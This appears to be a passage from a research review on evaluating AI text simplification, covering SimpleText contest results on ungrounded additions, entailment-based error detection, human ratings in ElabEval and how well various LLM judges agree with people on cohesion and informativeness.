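For the third part, two teams submitted versions of their systems with and without "grounding", meaning measures to keep the output to what the source supports. AIIRLab changed its prompts so that the model would return only the simplified text. Marturi and Elwazzan had Llama compare each finished simplification with the source and correct anything contradictory, invented or overgeneralised.

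The organisers then counted outputs that had an unmatched sentence left after every source sentence had been matched. The last two columns give SARI, the usual score for similarity to human simplifications.

| System | Outputs with extra content, ungrounded | Outputs with extra content, grounded | SARI, ungrounded | SARI, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIRLab, single sentences (two grounded versions) | 394 of 9,160 | 15 and 17 of 9,160 | 29.8 | 40.8 and 40.9 |
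| Marturi and Elwazzan, single sentences | 206 of 9,160 | 477 of 9,160 | 43.0 | 33.4 |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, whole abstracts | 538 of 666 | 504 of 666 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Better prompts reduced extra sentences from 4.3% of outputs to 0.2%. The separate correction step, which asked a model to remove unsupported content, more than doubled the extra content in single sentences and removed little of it from whole abstracts. It also raised the simplified abstracts' average reading level from US school grade 9.9 to 12.8, possibly because the model restored technical wording when it revised them against the source.

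SARI scores would not have revealed the problem, since the system that left extra content in 81% of its abstracts scored 42.9, higher than AIIRLab's grounded versions. The 81% figure is also rough. It counts only material at the end of an output, so it would include a helpful definition in the last sentence but miss an invented result in the middle.

### The 2026 contest

SimpleText 2026 replaced the word-alignment labels with five kinds of error: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. Judging by its name, grounded overgeneration is extra content that has some basis in the source. The organisers still count it as an error, in keeping with "and Nothing More".

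Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, describes the entry that came second among the teams, a DeBERTa entailment model fine-tuned on 350,000 labelled pairs. The model checks whether each simplified sentence is supported by the most relevant sentence in the source. It scored 0.81 for finding errors at the level of whole documents, just behind AIIRLab's 0.82, and named the kind of error correctly 80% of the time, compared with 83% for AIIRLab.

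These results are lower than the previous year's 0.99 but more meaningful. The 2026 score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers, so a system that always gave the same answer could not score above 0.5. The accuracy for naming errors is less impressive because sentences with no error were the most common class.

Condrey also reports that the best version of the model scored 0.92 on the development set but 0.81 on the test set, and that a simpler classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.70. A developer who relied on the development scores would expect far fewer mistakes than the check will make on new text.

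The simpler classifier relied most on the share of a sentence's words that do not appear in the source. By this measure, a correct definition of "artery" would look as suspicious as a made-up one. The classifier also used a sentence's position and the sentences around it, because errors tended to come late in a document and to follow one another. This pattern fits the account of models that finish simplifying and then keep writing.

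The same contest offered little reward for adding explanations. Condrey's simplifier had the highest SARI score of the sentence-level systems, 47.4, although two document-level systems did as well or better. Condrey prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to add no explanations or new information. The system then chose among several outputs with a formula that favoured keeping the source's words and a length between 55% and 85% of the original. Adding a 12-word definition to a 20-word sentence would make it 60% longer than the source, and the output would lose points.

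### Asking people whether an explanation helps

Alshatti and colleagues compared two prompts on two small models, mainly to test whether automatic scores can be used to identify good explanations. Their collection, ElabEval, contains 400 sentences by the models and 100 by Newsela's editors.

Two postgraduates with a background in linguistics and a university staff member, chosen from 11 candidates by a qualifying task, judged all 500 sentences. They agreed moderately well about cohesion (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) and were unanimous on 356 sentences. Repetition was the most common fault in the 190 sentences they all rejected, and only 27 of these contained hallucinations. A check for hallucinations alone would have addressed about one in seven of these rejected sentences. However, the two models were small, and larger ones may repeat themselves less.

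Agreement about informativeness was much lower, with an alpha of 0.24. The judges gave the same rating to 38 of 226 cohesive sentences. This is understandable, because the instructions asked whether "most people" would benefit, and each judge had to imagine those people. A judge who knows what a call centre does, for example, may think nobody needs it explained.

The judges also rejected five of the editors' own sentences. One explained that a grand jury decides "if a person should be charged with a crime". Alshatti and colleagues consider it accurate, and it seems useful to a child. They agree with the judges that the other four do not fit, and some of these are not explanations. One reads "But there was another question", and another is a note saying that Newsela has adapted someone's answers. If 4% of the 1,299 elaborations in ElabQUD are like these four, the collection contains about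 50 of them. Models trained on it would learn to produce some similar sentences, which would score well on metrics that compare an output with the editor's sentence.

Such scores also performed poorly. Alshatti and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a random cohesive sentence above a random incohesive one, where chance would give 50%. BERTScore and BLEU did so 55% of the time, and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, 52%. All three had correlations with informativeness between 0.19 and 0.27.

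### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no reference. It reads the passage, the added sentence and instructions like those for the human judges. Alshatti and colleagues tested nine models with three prompts: the full instructions, the full instructions with a request to reason step by step, and a shorter version with the same request. Half the sentences in the cohesion test were cohesive, so guessing would be right half the time. The ranges below cover the three prompts.

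| Judge | Agreement with people on cohesion (%) | Correlation with people on informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79–86 | 0.43–0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 75–82 | 0.40–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70–75 | 0.41–0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64–67 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 58–61 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53–58 | 0.27–0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51–56 | 0.41–0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 48–50 | 0.16–0.37 |

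Judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing, while the best large ones agreed with the human majority about five times in six. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse than Qwen3-Next despite being much larger. Size mattered even less for informativeness, where GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-4o. The informativeness correlations also overstate how well the judges did, because the test left out sentences that one person had called informative and another uninformative.

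Average agreement doesn't show whether a judge accepts too many sentences or rejects too many. With the full instructions, Gemma accepted 436 of the 462 sentences, so it would filter out almost nothing. DeepSeek accepted only 120, and people had accepted 98% of those, but it rejected nearly half of all the sentences that people found cohesive. Using DeepSeek as a filter would therefore remove many good explanations, which might be the right choice for a drug leaflet but not for a children's magazine.

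The clear cases were easier for the models. Of the 190 sentences that all three people rejected, GPT-5 accepted nine and GPT-4o three. Only one of these twelve acceptances involved a hallucination, and five involved repetition. One passage ends "Genes are passed down from parents", and the added sentence says that genes are passed down from parents to children. At least one of the two largest GPT models accepted it, despite instructions to reject repetition.

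Agreement with people is a questionable standard when people don't look up the facts. One passage says that big cats split into several species about 6 million years ago, and a model added that this period "was known as the Mesozoic Era". This was one of ten sentences with the highest informativeness ratings that the human majority accepted and every GPT judge rejected. Alshatti and colleagues take these rejections as a sign that the judges did not fully understand cohesion. But the Mesozoic ended about 66 million years ago, so rejecting this sentence was correct, whatever the reason. The judges' agreement scores of 84% or 86% therefore count some correct decisions as errors.

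The GPT judges also gave low scores to some additions that people found informative. In a passage about the librarian James Billington, who was still working at 85, a model added that he "feels a sense of accomplishment and satisfaction". The low score seems defensible here too, because the passage contains nothing about how he felt. People may have rated the addition as informative because it sounded like a natural continuation.

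### True sentences that help nobody

All the checks for support or truth compare a sentence with evidence. Usefulness also depends on what the text has already said, what it is about and what the reader knows. The table shows what an accurate check should find for four additions from ElabEval and its instructions.

| Passage | Addition | Implied by the passage | Supported by an encyclopedia | Helpful |
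|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes are passed down from parents | Genes are passed down from parents to children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few countries support a plan to fire missiles at Syria | Missiles can travel faster than Mach 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Big cats split into species 6 million years ago | This was the Mesozoic Era | No | No | No |
| A grand jury does not charge a police officer | A grand jury decides if a person should be charged | No | Yes | Yes |

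An entailment check against the passage would accept only the repetition and reject the one helpful explanation. A check against an encyclopedia would catch the false statement about the Mesozoic but accept the remark about the speed of missiles. That remark is true, so more evidence would not lead the check to reject it.

Removing false additions can raise the share that are true but unhelpful. Suppose a model writes 100 additions, of which 40 are true and helpful, 40 are true but unhelpful, and 20 are false. A check that removes 18 of the false ones and nothing else leaves 82 additions. Only 2 of these are false, but the share that are true but unhelpful has risen from 40% to 49%.

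Alshatti and colleagues propose replacing the single rating for informativeness with narrower questions about a defined audience, such as how crucial the information is for understanding the text and how many of the intended readers already know it. Human judges may agree more on these questions than on whether "most people" would benefit. Researchers can also measure directly how many readers already know the information, for example by asking a group of them what a grand jury does before showing them the article.
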